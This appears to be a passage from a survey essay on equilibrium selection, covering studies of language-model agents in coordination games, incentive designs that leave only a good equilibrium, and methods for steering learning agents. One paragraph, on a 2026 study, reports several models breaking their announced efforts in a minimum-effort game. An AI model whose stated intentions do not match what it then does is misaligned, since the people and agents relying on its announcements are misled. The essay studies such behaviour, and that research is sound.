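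False reports can also make agents look less cooperative than they are. In *Be Careful Who You Trust* (Liu, Dalton and colleagues, 2026), five copies of a model chose in turn between hunting stag and hunting hare. Stag yielded 4 if at least three agents chose it and 0 otherwise, while hare always yielded 2. A program reversed some agents' choices, both in the record that later agents saw and in the outcome. Groups succeeded 97 percent of the time when it reversed one agent's choices and 12 percent when it reversed four. With four reversals, the agents' original choices would have been enough for success in 78 percent of cases.

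Risk dominance favours stag in this setting, although the paper calls "all hunt hare" the risk-dominant equilibrium. If a hunter thinks each of the other four is equally likely to hunt stag or hare, the probability that at least two hunt stag is 11/16, and hunting stag is the better choice whenever that probability exceeds 1/2. Payoff dominance also favours stag, so the high success rate can't show which criterion better describes the agents.

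Agents don't always do what they announce, even when they have no reason to mislead. In *When Agents Lie* (2026), Shi, Zhang and colleagues had five copies of a model announce their efforts before each round of a minimum-effort game. An agent that plans a low effort in this game gains nothing by persuading the others to choose a high one. Claude Opus 4.6 did what it announced in all 1,000 cases. GPT-5.2 broke 57 percent of its announcements in the first round and 11 percent in the last, and Llama-4-Maverick's rate fell from 72 to 10 percent. Some of these departures may have been sensible, since an agent that announces 5 and then hears another announce 2 should lower its effort. In mixed groups across the study's six games, some models treated announcements as binding and others didn't, which in some pairings left one model with lower payoffs through all ten rounds.

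### Conventions among equal names

When all equilibria have the same payoffs, neither payoff dominance nor risk dominance can select one. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) studied this case in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, using populations of 24 copies of a model. In each interaction, two random agents each chose a letter from a list of ten, gaining points if they matched and losing points if they didn't. Each agent remembered its last five interactions, and the prompt didn't mention that it belonged to a population.

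With three of the four models, all agents were using the same letter by round 15, while the fourth, Llama 2, took longer. Populations of 200 also reached agreement. When agents could choose from the whole alphabet, they always settled on A, which most of them preferred from the start.

Populations choosing between two letters favoured one of them even when individual agents showed no preference in their first choice, an effect Flint Ashery and colleagues call collective bias. In one such case, agents repeated their letter 99.4 percent of the time after a match in their first interaction and switched 97.3 percent of the time after a mismatch. By the third interaction, they treated the two letters differently. After one history they chose M 85 percent of the time, but after the same history with the letters swapped they chose Q only 45 percent of the time. Each agent therefore had a bias that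 appeared only once it had past interactions to remember, and repeated interaction amplified that bias.

The researchers also added committed agents that always used the other letter. Once this minority was large enough, the whole population switched. Overturning the favoured letter took a larger minority than overturning the weaker one, as we would expect if the favoured letter had a larger basin of attraction. With Llama 3.1, populations could abandon the weaker letter without any committed agents, which resembles stochastic stability.

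Christopher Barrie and Petter Törnberg objected that the models might be recalling how such games end. When they showed a model the prompt, it identified a coordination game, recommended repeating a successful choice and predicted rapid agreement. Flint Ashery and colleagues answered in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) that an agent can't predict which letter will win from knowing the game. They also found that every model they asked described the game as having only one opponent. Repeating the first successful letter works for a pair, but in a population it would leave different pairs using different letters.

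The reply is convincing about which letter wins and about the switches that minorities cause, but less so about agreement itself. The agents could have recalled the rule of repeating what works, and a simple mathematical model with similar rules also reaches agreement.

### Shared salience and shared bias

*Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) compares models with people who had answered multiple-choice questions in Amsterdam and Nottingham. Some instructions were only to pick an option, and others were to match a partner. Each score in the table is the chance that two answers match, divided by the chance under random choice. With five options, a score of 2.5 means a 50 percent chance of matching.

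| | Just pick | Match a partner |
|---|---|---|
| People, Amsterdam | 1.12 | 1.85 |
| Llama models | 2.02 | 2.24 |
| Qwen models | 1.77 | 1.92 |
| People, Nottingham | 1.20 | 2.18 |
| Llama models | 2.21 | 2.50 |
| Qwen models | 1.99 | 2.14 |

Llama models matched each other more often than people did, but they matched nearly as often when they weren't trying to. People improved much more than the models when they had a reason to coordinate. The models' success therefore comes largely from shared biases, and it shrinks when their biases differ. When Aharon and colleagues combined models from several families, people clearly did better than the models on the Nottingham questions.

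Most people who were trying to match each other's choice among Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada and Ontario chose Florida, while models tended to choose whichever option came first. Among the years 1978 to 1981 and 2000, people often chose 2000, while many models chose 1979, the only prime number. The models evidently weren't recalling the human answers. More reasoning didn't reliably help GPT-oss-120B, which often wrote a long justification and then chose the first option, even though the order was random.

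### Copies and strangers

In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026), agents had to coordinate without earlier contact. In one game, Alice sees a cat or a dog behind a wall and Bob has to guess which it is. A correct guess earns the pair a reward of 10, and a wrong one loses them 10. Alice can signal with a light bulb, which doesn't affect the reward, or remove the wall so that Bob can see the animal, which reduces the reward by 5. She can also end the game for a reward of 1, and Bob can decline to guess for a reward of 0.5.

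"Light on means cat" and "light on means dog" are equally good conventions. If Bob is going to guess, signalling with the light is better than removing the wall, which guarantees 5, only if he interprets the light correctly with probability above 3/4. A pair with no shared convention should therefore remove the wall. Many agents instead chose a convention and called it natural, but Gemini 3 Pro took "on" to mean cat while GPT-5.2 took it to mean dog.

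The models also wrote programs that could play either role. The table shows average scores.

| Model | One program in both roles | Two programs by the same model | Programs by different models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 10.0 | 10.0 | −1.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 9.6 | 9.5 | −3.0 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 10.0 | 3.3 | 0.7 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 10.0 | −3.3 | 0.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9.2 | −7.5 | 1.2 |

The middle column covers only three pairs of programs per model, but it shows that the same model may choose opposite conventions on different occasions. Agents did worse when told that their partner was a copy. When GPT-5.2 played Alice, this information reduced how often it removed the wall from about 75 percent of the time to about 5 percent.

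Greater capability didn't reliably help. Qwen3-14B nearly always removed the wall, while the much larger Qwen3-Max-Thinking always turned on the light. With more reasoning effort, GPT-5 mini's average score with a copy of itself fell from 3.2 to 0.9, because it more often imagined a shared convention. Claude Opus 5 improved, from never removing the wall at low effort to removing it 74 percent of the time at high effort. GPT-5.6 Sol removed it only 11 percent of the time even at high effort.

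Another game set payoff dominance against salience. One lever had the highest payoff, and another had a big red arrow. Gemini 3 Pro reliably chose the lever with the highest payoff, but Claude Opus 4.5 chose the one with the arrow in all six runs. Either rule would work if both partners used it, but mixed pairs often failed to coordinate.

Repetition helps copies of a model build a convention. Over ten rounds of a similar signalling game, pairs of Grok 4.1 Fast averaged 96 points out of 100 and pairs of GPT-5.2 averaged 83, compared with 50 for always taking the safe option. But *High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* (2026) reports that groups of models with limited feedback overreacted and kept switching from round to round, unlike human groups.

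Models also do poorly when the players' preferences conflict. Elif Akata and colleagues found that models played the repeated battle of the sexes poorly, and *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026), a review of 15 studies, lists them as doing worse than people. With payoffs of 3 and 1, partners who take turns average 2 each. Turn-taking is a familiar solution, so a model that recalled and applied it should have done well. Coordination improved when the model was asked to predict the other player's choice before making its own, a remedy that van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) discuss in *Agentic Large Language Models*.

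Copies of a model could coordinate more reliably if their provider chose a plan for all of them. Shaki, Hartman and colleagues (2026), in *Who Is Really Playing?*, analyse providers that each advise many players and try to maximise those players' total payoff. They prove that shared advice can create new equilibria only if some provider advises players in more than one role.

In the original stag hunt, suppose hunters meet at random, one provider advises a share s of them, and everyone else hunts hare. The provider's clients average 4s if it tells them all to hunt stag and 2 if it tells them all to hunt hare. It should recommend stag if s is above 1/2, and "everyone hunts hare" is then no longer an equilibrium. For a hunter who decides alone, stag is the better choice only if the other hunter is more than 2/3 likely to hunt stag. The provider's result depends on clients following the advice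 and on the provider caring about their combined payoff. Shaki and colleagues note that providers today typically design their models to help each user individually.

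## Incentives that remove the bad equilibrium

In the stag hunt, both hunters choosing stag is already an equilibrium, so a designer who only needs it to be one doesn't have to pay them anything. But they may still both hunt hare. Unique implementation means designing incentives so that the desired outcome is the only equilibrium, and it usually costs more. *Monitoring Hierarchies in Knowledge Production* (2026) compares the two standards for a team whose members can work or shirk. Under the cheapest contract that makes everyone working an equilibrium, everyone shirking is also an equilibrium, and the employer has to pay more to rule that out.

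### A bonus that never falls due

Suppose a designer pays Ann 2.10 for hunting stag. Stag then gives her 6.10 if Bob hunts stag and 2.10 if he doesn't, compared with 3 and 2 from hare, so she hunts stag whatever she expects him to do. Bob can work this out, so he hunts stag too, which gives him 4 instead of 3. Paying one hunter is therefore enough to remove the equilibrium in which both hunt hare.

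The designer can get the same result for nothing by promising Ann the 2.10 only if she hunts stag and Bob hunts hare. Stag is still her better choice whatever Bob does, since it gives her 4 instead of 3 if he hunts stag and 2.10 instead of 2 if he hunts hare. Bob then hunts stag too, so the designer never pays the bonus. But the designer has to be able to observe both hunters' choices, and Ann has to believe that she would be paid if Bob hunted hare.

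Monderer and Tennenholtz (2011), in *K-Implementation*, study an outsider who can promise payments but can't fine anyone, forbid an action or change the rules. They assume only that players avoid dominated actions. In a finite game where everyone has at least two actions, the outsider can secure an outcome at no cost if and only if it is a Nash equilibrium. Any other outcome costs the sum of what each player would gain by deviating alone. Getting Ann to hunt stag while Bob hunts hare would cost 3, because Ann would gain 2 by switching to hare and Bob would gain 1 by switching to stag.

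The theorem applies to bad equilibria too. If someone promises each hunter 1.10 for hunting hare while the other hunts stag, hare becomes dominant for both, and again the promise costs nothing. Segal (1999), in *Contracting with Externalities*, discusses a monopolist who asks buyers to sign contracts that bar them from buying from a rival. Each signature makes the rival less likely to enter the market, which hurts the other buyers. Segal reports that he and Michael Whinston found that buyers who decide one after another may all sign without compensation, even though they would all prefer that everyone refuse.

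### Deposit insurance and assurance contracts

The best-known promise of this kind is deposit insurance. In a 1983 paper, Douglas Diamond and Philip Dybvig modeled a bank that makes long-term investments but lets depositors withdraw at any time. If everyone withdraws at once, the bank has to sell its investments at a loss and can't repay everyone. Depositors should therefore withdraw if they expect a run and leave their money in the bank if they don't. Insurance removes the reason to run, and the insurer pays nothing if nobody runs.

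The same promise would reassure the lenders in Summers's puzzle, who withdraw because they are unsure what the others will do. If a trusted insurer promises to cover any loss, staying earns either $1 or nothing, so it is never worse than withdrawing.

Alexander Tabarrok applied the idea to public goods in 1998 with his dominant assurance contract. Suppose ten neighbours would each gain 15 from a new path, and it can go ahead only if all ten pay 10. An ordinary assurance contract refunds everyone who signed if the project fails. "Nobody signs" is still an equilibrium, because signing and refusing both give 0 when others refuse. Tabarrok's contract adds a bonus, say 1, for everyone who signed if the project fails. Signing now gives a neighbour 5 instead of 0 if all the others sign, and 1 instead of 0 if they don't. Everyone therefore signs, and the organiser never owes the bonus.

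The example works only if every neighbour's payment is needed. If eight payments were enough, a neighbour who expected eight others to sign would rather refuse and use the path for free, so signing would no longer be dominant. The bonus removes the need to trust that the others will sign, but it does not prevent free-riding.

### Divide and conquer

Often a designer cannot make one person's payment depend on what others do. A shop that wants customers to join a loyalty scheme, for example, will rarely offer one customer a contract that depends on what another does. The designer can then use only unconditional payments, like Ann's 2.10, and has to decide who gets them.

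Segal (2003) analysed this problem in *Coordination and discrimination in contracting with externalities*. When actions are strategic complements, a scheme of separate contracts can guarantee the desired outcome only through what economists call divide and conquer. The designer pays one person enough to join regardless of what the others do, pays the next enough to join given that the first has, and so on. Later people need less because they can count on more others joining.

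A designer who pays people to join a project spends less by starting with someone who gains little from the others' participation but whose own participation benefits the others a lot. Suppose joining costs Ann and Bob 4 each. If both join, Ann gains 1 from Bob's participation, while Bob gains 6 from hers. If the designer pays Ann 4, Bob joins without payment, because he gains 6 for a cost of 4. If the designer starts by paying Bob 4, Ann still needs another 3, for a total of 7.

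József Sákovics and Jakub Steiner found a similar rule for subsidies in a global game. Chan (2025), in *Weight-ranked divide-and-conquer contracts*, restates it as a ranking of people by how much they value others' participation, divided by how much their own participation matters. Those with the lowest ratio come first. Chan also generalises the rule to networks. Having more connections doesn't give a person priority in his model, because a well-connected person receives more from the network as well as giving more to it, and the two effects cancel out.

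Chan proves that, in a large class of games, planning for the worst equilibrium costs no more than planning on the much less pessimistic assumption that people will play the equilibrium with the highest potential. This can happen in the stag hunt if the designer can charge hunters for hunting stag as well as pay them. Paying Ann 2 and charging Bob 1 puts both on the verge of hunting stag, at a net cost of 1. A designer who instead trusts the hunters to play the equilibrium with the higher potential has to raise the potential of "both hunt stag" from −1 to 0, which also costs 1, for instance by paying each hunter 0.50. Only a more optimistic designer can spend less. If the designer can pay but not charge, planning for the worst equilibrium costs 2, while the less pessimistic plan still costs 1.

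### Equal workers, unequal pay

In many teams an employer can see only whether the project succeeded, so a bonus can't depend on who worked. Winter showed in *Incentives and Discrimination* (2003) that paying identical workers different amounts may then be the cheapest way to guarantee effort.

In his main model, each of n workers has one task, and the project succeeds only if every task does. Working costs c and ensures that the task succeeds, while a shirker's task succeeds with probability p. Everyone chooses at the same time, and the employer pays bonuses only if the project succeeds. If k of the others work, a worker is indifferent between working and shirking at a bonus of

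v(k) = c / [(1 − p) × p^(n − k − 1)].

When fewer colleagues work, one person's effort is less likely to make the difference, so the bonus has to be larger.

With three workers, c = 1 and p = 1/2, the formula gives 2 for a worker whose two colleagues both work, 4 if only one does and 8 if neither does. Offering each worker slightly more than 2 makes "all work" an equilibrium, but "all shirk" is one too, because a lone worker would raise the chance of success only from 1/8 to 1/4, which is worth about 0.25 to that worker, less than c. To rule out "all shirk", the employer offers one worker slightly more than 8, another slightly more than 4 and the last slightly more than 2, for a total of about 14. With equal pay, each worker would have to be offered more than 8, for a total of more than 24.

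These gaps have almost nothing to do with merit. In lecture slides from 2024, Winter gives the workers nearly identical costs of 1, 1.00001 and 1.00002, but the optimal bonuses are 8, 4.00004 and 2.00004. He proves that the best scheme pays everyone differently exactly when each extra worker adds more to the chance of success than the one before. If the workers can agree on a joint plan, equal bonuses of about 2 are enough. The guarantee costs even less if they work in turn and can see what happened earlier, because anyone who shirks then discourages everyone who comes later. In the same example, bonuses slightly above 1.14, 1.33 and 2 would then be enough.

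Unequal pay is partly a result of the employer's poor information about what each worker does. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026), a review of two research traditions, contrasts Winter's result with a scheme in which the employer observes each worker's action and can make one worker's reward depend on what the others did. Working can then be a dominant strategy for everyone, without discrimination and with arbitrarily small bonuses.

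When people differ, the order in which the designer persuades them can magnify the difference. Halac, Kremer and Winter (2020), in *Raising Capital from Heterogeneous Investors*, study a firm whose project succeeds only if it raises more than an uncertain amount. Suppose that amount is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 4 million dollars, and that investors lose their money if the project fails. One investor has 3 million and another has 1 million. The large investor's money alone would give the project a 3/4 chance, so that investor needs a promise of 4 million to invest regardless of what the other does. The small investor, knowing this, needs only the 1 million back. If the firm started with the small investor, whose money alone would give the project a 1/4 chance, it would have to promise that investor 4 million and the large investor 3 million, for a total of 7 million instead of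 5.

So the large investor earns a return of a third and the small one earns nothing. With two investors of 2 million each, the firm would have to promise 6 million, so unequal investors cost it less. Halac and colleagues prove that both patterns hold for a broad class of distributions of the required amount, and conclude that doubt about what others will do may be an important source of inequality.

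### Hiding the ranking

Winter assumed that all workers can see each other's contracts. In *Rank Uncertainty in Organizations* (2020), Halac, Lipnowski and Rappoport found that an employer can guarantee effort at lower cost by keeping contracts private, and that identical workers should then get the same pay.

For two workers, the employer secretly draws a number from 1 to 100, gives it to one worker at random, and gives the next number up to the other. With c = 1 and p = 1/2, a worker with number 1 gets a bonus of slightly more than 4, which is enough to make them work even if the other doesn't. A worker with number 2 knows that the other is equally likely to have 1 or 3, so there is at least an even chance that the other works, and a bonus of slightly more than 8/3 is enough. The same reasoning applies to each number up to 100, and a worker with 101 gets about 2. Both workers almost always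 get about 8/3, so the total is about 5.33, compared with 6 for a public ranking.

The employer saves money because reassuring a worker reduces the necessary bonus most when that worker is most pessimistic. Moving a worker from certainty that the other will shirk to even odds cuts the bonus by 1.33, while moving from even odds to certainty that the other will work cuts it by only 0.67. The employer therefore pays less in total when both workers are equally unsure than when one has all the doubt.

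If workers can show each other their contracts, however, Halac and colleagues find that the employer can't count on doing any better than with public contracts. They suggest this may help explain why many firms forbid staff to discuss pay. The employer must also be able to commit to the random draw. Miklós-Thal and Shaffer (2017), in *Private contracting with externalities*, consider a principal who makes private offers without such a commitment. They show that divide-and-conquer offers can't arise in equilibrium if people who receive an unexpected offer don't change their beliefs about what others received.

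Yuan (2026), in *Costless Coordination through Public Contracting*, proposes a scheme with equal pay and no secrets. In her two-worker example, working costs 200 and a shirker's task succeeds with probability 1/3. One worker publicly chooses between "collaborate", which promises both workers 303 if the project succeeds, and "monopolize", which promises that worker 906 and the other nothing. Monopolizing is worth 102 to the chooser. Collaborating and then shirking is worth at most 101, so the chooser would never do it. The other worker can therefore infer that a chooser who collaborates will work, and so works too, which makes collaborating worth 103 to the chooser.

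The next table applies the different schemes to the team of three. Each bonus has to be slightly higher than shown.

| Scheme | Bonuses | Total | Is "all work" the only outcome? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal pay, enough if the others work | 2, 2, 2 | 6 | No |
| Equal pay, enough to work alone | 8, 8, 8 | 24 | Yes |
| Public ranking | 8, 4, 2 | 14 | Yes |
| Hidden ranking | 3.43 each | 10.29 | Yes |
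| Public choice of contract | 2, 2, 2 | 6 | Yes, if workers draw the right inference |

Yuan's scheme is the cheapest guarantee in the table, but it relies the most on the workers' reasoning. Her two-worker example has another equilibrium, in which the chooser monopolizes because the other worker would respond to "collaborate" by shirking. This equilibrium is ruled out only if the other worker infers an intention from the chooser's earlier choice, as bidders in the auction experiments seem to have done.

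A designer may also be able to remove an equilibrium without paying anyone. In a 2024 paper, Stephen Morris, Daisuke Oyama and Satoru Takahashi asked what a designer can achieve by controlling only what players know, if the players will settle on the worst remaining equilibrium. Suppose that one season in five is so good that a stag hunter gets 3 extra whatever the partner does, and that only the designer knows which kind of season it is. If the designer says nothing, or announces the season to both hunters, "both hunt hare" is still an equilibrium in ordinary seasons.

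Private messages can eliminate the bad equilibrium. The designer gives the hunters consecutive numbers, as in the pay scheme, but gives out number 1 only in good seasons. A hunter with number 1 hunts stag regardless of what the other hunter does. A hunter with a middle number has at least an even chance of a partner who hunts stag, and some chance of a good season. Stag is then worth at least 2.58 on average, compared with 2.50 for hare, so the hunters hunt stag in every season. The contagion is the same as in a global game, except that the designer creates the private noise on purpose.

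### Do people follow the chain?

All the ranking schemes rely on iterated dominance, so they fail if people don't trust each other to follow the reasoning. Goerg, Kube and Zultan (2009), in *Treating Equals Unequally*, tested this with teams of three over six rounds. Working cost each member 90. The team produced 20, 40, 65 or 100 units when none, one, two or three members worked. In some teams everyone earned 4 per unit, and in others the three members earned 3, 4 and 5 per unit.

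With unequal pay, the best-paid member gains 100 by working alone, the next gains 100 by joining the first, and the worst-paid gains 105 by joining both. Each gain exceeds the cost of working, so "all work" is the only equilibrium. With equal pay, a member who works alone gains only 80, so "all shirk" is also an equilibrium.

People worked 91.7 percent of the time with unequal pay and 72.2 percent with equal pay, although the employer's cost per unit was the same. The difference was just short of significance at the 5 percent level. In the first round, all 12 of the best-paid members worked, as did 11 of the 12 in the middle and 9 of the 12 worst-paid. Doubts about the longer chains of reasoning could explain this pattern, but so could resentment of low pay. Goerg and colleagues calculate that even a mild dislike of earning less than others could bring back the "all shirk" equilibrium. They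 found little sign of this, and the worst-paid members worked 89 percent of the time overall.

With three people, only two steps of reasoning are needed after the best-paid member's choice. With a hidden ranking that uses numbers up to 101, about a hundred are needed, and there is much less reason to expect people to follow the reasoning that far. A designer can shorten the chain by using fewer numbers, but then has to pay the high bonus for number 1 more often.

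### Unknown payoffs and doubtful promises

A designer who doesn't know the payoffs may promise too little. If a lone stag hunter loses 2.50 instead of 2, a bonus of 2.10 leaves the hare equilibrium in place. Promising far more than necessary creates other problems, even if the bonus should never fall due. If Ann gets more than 4 whenever Bob hunts hare, she would prefer that he did, and may try to discourage him from hunting stag. If the bonus is above 5, the two can profit at the designer's expense by having Bob hunt hare, because Ann's bonus and Bob's 3 add up to more than the 8 they would get by hunting stag together.

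Monderer and Tennenholtz show that the problem can be worse when players have private information. If the right action depends on something only the player knows, a payer who sees only actions has to promise the same payments whatever the player knows. In their example, one type of player needs to be promised at least 7 more for the first action than for the second, while another type needs to be promised at least 1 less, so no payment scheme can satisfy both.

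Ann also has to believe the promise. Suppose she thinks the designer would pay a promised bonus of 2 with probability r. Stag is then her best response if Bob hunts stag with probability at least

2(1 − r) / (3 − 2r).

This threshold is 2/3 if she has no faith in the promise, 1/2 if r is 1/2, and 1/6 if r is 0.9. A doubtful promise can still help her choose stag, but it no longer makes stag dominant. At r = 1/2, the designer would have to promise more than 4 to restore dominance, and a bonus that large, if paid, would leave her better off when Bob didn't choose stag than when he did. Diamond and Dybvig thought governments had an advantage over private insurers in making credible promises, because a government can raise taxes while a private insurer can promise only what its reserves will cover.

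These promises are expensive in large groups because someone will usually fail to act as planned. Segal considers a small chance that each person can't respond to an offer, for example because an acceptance gets lost in the mail. Suppose this chance is 1 percent in Tabarrok's contract. With ten neighbours, all the signatures arrive about 90 percent of the time. With 100, they all arrive only 37 percent of the time, so the organiser owes a bonus to nearly everyone in almost two thirds of cases. With 1,000, the project almost never goes ahead. Requiring fewer signatures would make the project less likely to fail, but would give people a reason to let others pay.

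## Steering learning agents towards a chosen equilibrium

A designer can change what human players are paid and what they know, and if the players are programs, can also change how they learn, train them on a different game, or bind them to a rule that others can inspect. Ordinary learners that start near random play settle on hare in the stag hunt, so several of these methods aim to get them to play stag instead.

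### Learning that allows for the partner's learning

An ordinary policy-gradient agent treats its partner's policy as fixed while it adjusts its own. In 2018, Jakob Foerster and colleagues introduced Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA). A LOLA agent assumes that its partner is also about to take a learning step, and accounts for how its own policy will affect that step.

Let p be the probability that Ann hunts stag and q the probability that Bob does. If Ann raises p, her expected payoff changes at a rate of 3q − 2. When both probabilities are 1/2, this rate is −0.5, so an ordinary learner moves towards hare. Bob's payoff changes at a rate of 3p − 2 as he raises q, so if his learning rate is 0.1, a small increase in p raises his next q by 0.3 times as much. Ann gains from a higher q at a rate of 1 + 3p, or 2.5 here. If she accounts for her effect on Bob's learning, she adds 0.3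 × 2.5 = 0.75 to her own rate, which turns −0.5 into +0.25 and moves her towards stag. If both agents learn this way and start with equal probabilities, they reach stag from any starting probability above about 0.44, compared with 0.67 for ordinary learners.

Shcherbinin and colleagues studied Meta-MAPG, a descendant of LOLA that looks several learning steps ahead. It raised the share of starting points that led to stag from 27.0 to 42.6 percent. Its correction has one part for the agent's effect on its own later learning and another for its effect on the partner's. The researchers tested each part separately in 100 runs of the stag hunt and of a repeated prisoner's dilemma. The table shows how often the agents ended up cooperating.

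| Later learning the agent takes into account | Stag hunt | Repeated prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27% | 8% |
| Its own | 27% | 8% |
| Its partner's | 42% | 32% |
| Both | 42% | 37% |

The improvement in the stag hunt comes entirely from the effect on the partner. Larger learning steps don't explain it, because ordinary learners with steps of a similar size reached stag only 27.2 percent of the time. The outcome changed from hare to stag for 72 of the 441 starting points, and from stag to hare for none.

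The correction usually isn't zero at an equilibrium, so agents that keep using it may settle at a point that isn't an equilibrium of the original game. Shcherbinin and colleagues therefore fade it out once the agents are in the right basin of attraction. They proved that ordinary learning then takes the agents to the original equilibrium, provided they are close enough to it when the correction fades and stay close. In the stag hunt, agents cooperated in 42.5 percent of runs when the correction was switched off and 41.25 percent when it stayed on. Switching it off didn't reduce cooperation, but the experiment doesn't show that switching it off was necessary.

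Choosing when to switch off the correction is harder with neural networks. In Overcooked, none of the 25 pairs whose correction stopped at a fixed time learned the task. An agent also needs to know a lot about its partner's rewards and learning rule, which is easier to arrange when one designer trains both.

### Paying agents that learn

A designer who can't change how the agents learn can pay them instead. In *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium*, Zhang, Farina and colleagues (2023) studied a mediator who watches a repeated game and can add to the players' payoffs but not reduce them. The only assumption about the players is that they are no-regret learners, which means that each player's average regret per round shrinks to zero. A player's regret is how much more it would have earned by always taking the single action that was best in hindsight.

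Suppose the mediator promises 3 to any hunter who hunts stag while the other hunts hare. Stag then pays exactly 1 more than hare whatever the partner does, so each time an agent hunts hare, its regret relative to always hunting stag grows by 1. If each agent's total regret after T rounds is at most 2√T, each agent hunts hare at most 200 times on average in 10,000 rounds. The mediator therefore pays at most 1,200 in total on average, or 0.12 per round. Over a million rounds, the maximum total rises to 12,000, which is only 0.012 per round.

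In Monderer and Tennenholtz's model, the outsider can secure the stag equilibrium by promising a bonus it never has to pay, because the players never choose a dominated action. Learners have to find out which actions are dominated, so the outsider sometimes has to pay the bonus.

Zhang and colleagues proved that no fixed total budget is enough in general. In their counterexample, the learners stay at the bad equilibrium whenever the payments leave it an equilibrium. Otherwise, they choose a combination of actions for which the mediator must pay more than 1/2. With a budget of B, this can happen fewer than 2B times, after which the learners return to the bad equilibrium for good. Their regret still grows slowly enough for them to count as no-regret learners.

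A mediator can steer the players with a total budget that grows more slowly than the number of rounds, T. With payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the mediator offers 1 to a player who follows the target equilibrium when someone else doesn't, plus a small bonus α for following it regardless of what the others do. The bonus breaks ties, which matters when the target isn't a strict equilibrium. With a larger α, the players learn faster but the mediator pays more in every round. If the players' regret grows like √T, then with the best choice of α the average payment and the distance from the target both shrink at least as fast as 1/T^(1/4).

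Steering is harder when a game has several moves and the mediator sees only the moves players actually make. In one version of the stag hunt, n hunters choose without knowing whether they are alone or part of a group hunt. A group hunt ends as soon as someone chooses hare. Paying people who hunt stag alone would work, but the mediator would have to keep paying them after everyone had learned to hunt stag. The only other useful place for a bonus is a group hunt in which the first hunter chooses stag and the next chooses hare. That sequence is so rare that the bonus would have to be at least n times the value of a hare, so no fixed limit on single payments works for groups of every size. Steering is possible if the limit can rise over time, but payments and errors are only guaranteed to shrink like 1/T^(1/8).

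In experiments with a standard regret-minimising algorithm, a small fixed limit on payments was enough to reach the exact target in most of the games tested. If the target is a mixed equilibrium, the mediator also needs to be able to give advice, since payments alone can fail to produce it.

### Training on a different game

Zhenggang Tang and colleagues proposed another approach in 2021. They train agents on versions of the game with random rewards, test the resulting policies in the original game, and continue training the best ones there. For example, suppose all four payoffs in a symmetric two-player game are independent draws from the same distribution. A pair of agents that each start with a 50 percent chance of hunting stag will learn to always hunt stag in 3/8 of such games. If a pair is trained on each of ten random games, there is a 99 percent chance that at least one pair learns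 to do so. When that pair returns to the original payoffs, its probability of hunting stag is already above 2/3, so it keeps hunting stag.

Other-Play, which Hengyuan Hu and colleagues introduced in 2020, trains agents not to rely on conventions that an unfamiliar partner may not share. During training, the algorithm randomly relabels the partner's actions in ways that leave the game unchanged. Suppose two players each pull one of ten levers and score only if they choose the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. Agents that always train together can settle on any of the nine. With relabelling, two agents that each favour one of the nine match only one time in nine and score 0.11 on average, so they learn to pull the tenth.

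In the light-bulb game that language models played, Other-Play would teach Alice to remove the wall for a guaranteed payoff of 5, because signalling earns an average of 0 when the signal's meaning is randomly relabelled. Other-Play doesn't help in the stag hunt, where the two actions have different payoffs and so can't be relabelled as each other. The designer also has to know which relabellings leave the game unchanged.

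### Published reaction functions

Designers can also commit their agents to rules for responding to each other. In *Smart contracts and reaction-function games* (Gudmundsson and Hougaard, 2026), each player commits to a reaction function, a rule that gives the player's action for every action the others might take. A smart contract, a program on a blockchain that nobody can change once it is running, would enforce the rule. An outcome is possible only if it is a fixed point, where every player's action follows their rule given the others' actions.

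In the stag hunt, each hunter can choose from four rules: always hunt stag, always hunt hare, do the same as the other, or do the opposite. If both publish "do the same", hunting stag together and hunting hare together are both fixed points. Gudmundsson and Hougaard assume that players judge a set of rules by the fixed point they like best, so both hunters expect a payoff of 4. "Do the same" is safe because a hunter who uses it never hunts stag alone. Against any of the first three rules, it does at least as well as any other rule.

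This solution depends heavily on the assumption about fixed points. A program that searches for a fixed point will stop at whichever one it starts from, stag or hare. The contract removes the risk of hunting stag alone, but whoever writes the search procedure still selects the equilibrium. In the battle of the sexes, the players prefer different fixed points of "do the same", so these rules don't form an equilibrium in Gudmundsson and Hougaard's sense.

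### Rewarding randomness

Teams of language models can often divide a task in several workable ways, but fail if their members follow different ones. In *DICE*, Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2026) try to leave only one equilibrium by rewarding agents for entropy, a measure of how random their choices are. A temperature sets the size of this reward and can vary between agents and situations. If the reward is large enough relative to the agents' influence on each other, there is provably a single equilibrium, and a suitable learning rule converges to it.

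A unique equilibrium isn't necessarily a good one. In the stag hunt, rewarding entropy leads to the same resting points as exploring with the logit rule, so at a temperature of 1 the agents mostly hunt hare. A designer who wants them to hunt stag could instead choose a policy that already favours it and penalise departures from that policy. If the chosen policy hunts stag 90 percent of the time, the only equilibrium at the same temperature has each agent hunting stag more than 95 percent of the time.

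DICE improved average results on six reasoning and planning benchmarks by 4.3 percentage points when it controlled the prompts of unchanged models, and by 8.5 points when it fine-tuned them. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that their condition for a unique equilibrium can be too conservative for large language models, and treat it mainly as a design principle. The gains are therefore good evidence that the method works, but weaker evidence that it works by leaving a single equilibrium.

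### Designers who want different equilibria

These methods are harder to use when different designers build the agents and prefer different outcomes. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with an uneven battle of the sexes. If both agents choose B, one gets 4 and the other gets 1. If both choose S, they get 2 each, and if they differ, they get nothing. A designer could reasonably prefer B because it gives the larger total, S because it is better for the worse-off player, or a shared coin toss between the two because its average payoffs, 3 and 1.5, have the largest product.

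Designers can rule out some equilibria more easily. Given a choice between payoffs of (15, 10) and (1, 11), no principle that treats the players impartially would favour (1, 11). In a symmetric game where the players share a coin, all such principles recommend a fair toss to decide between the equilibria.

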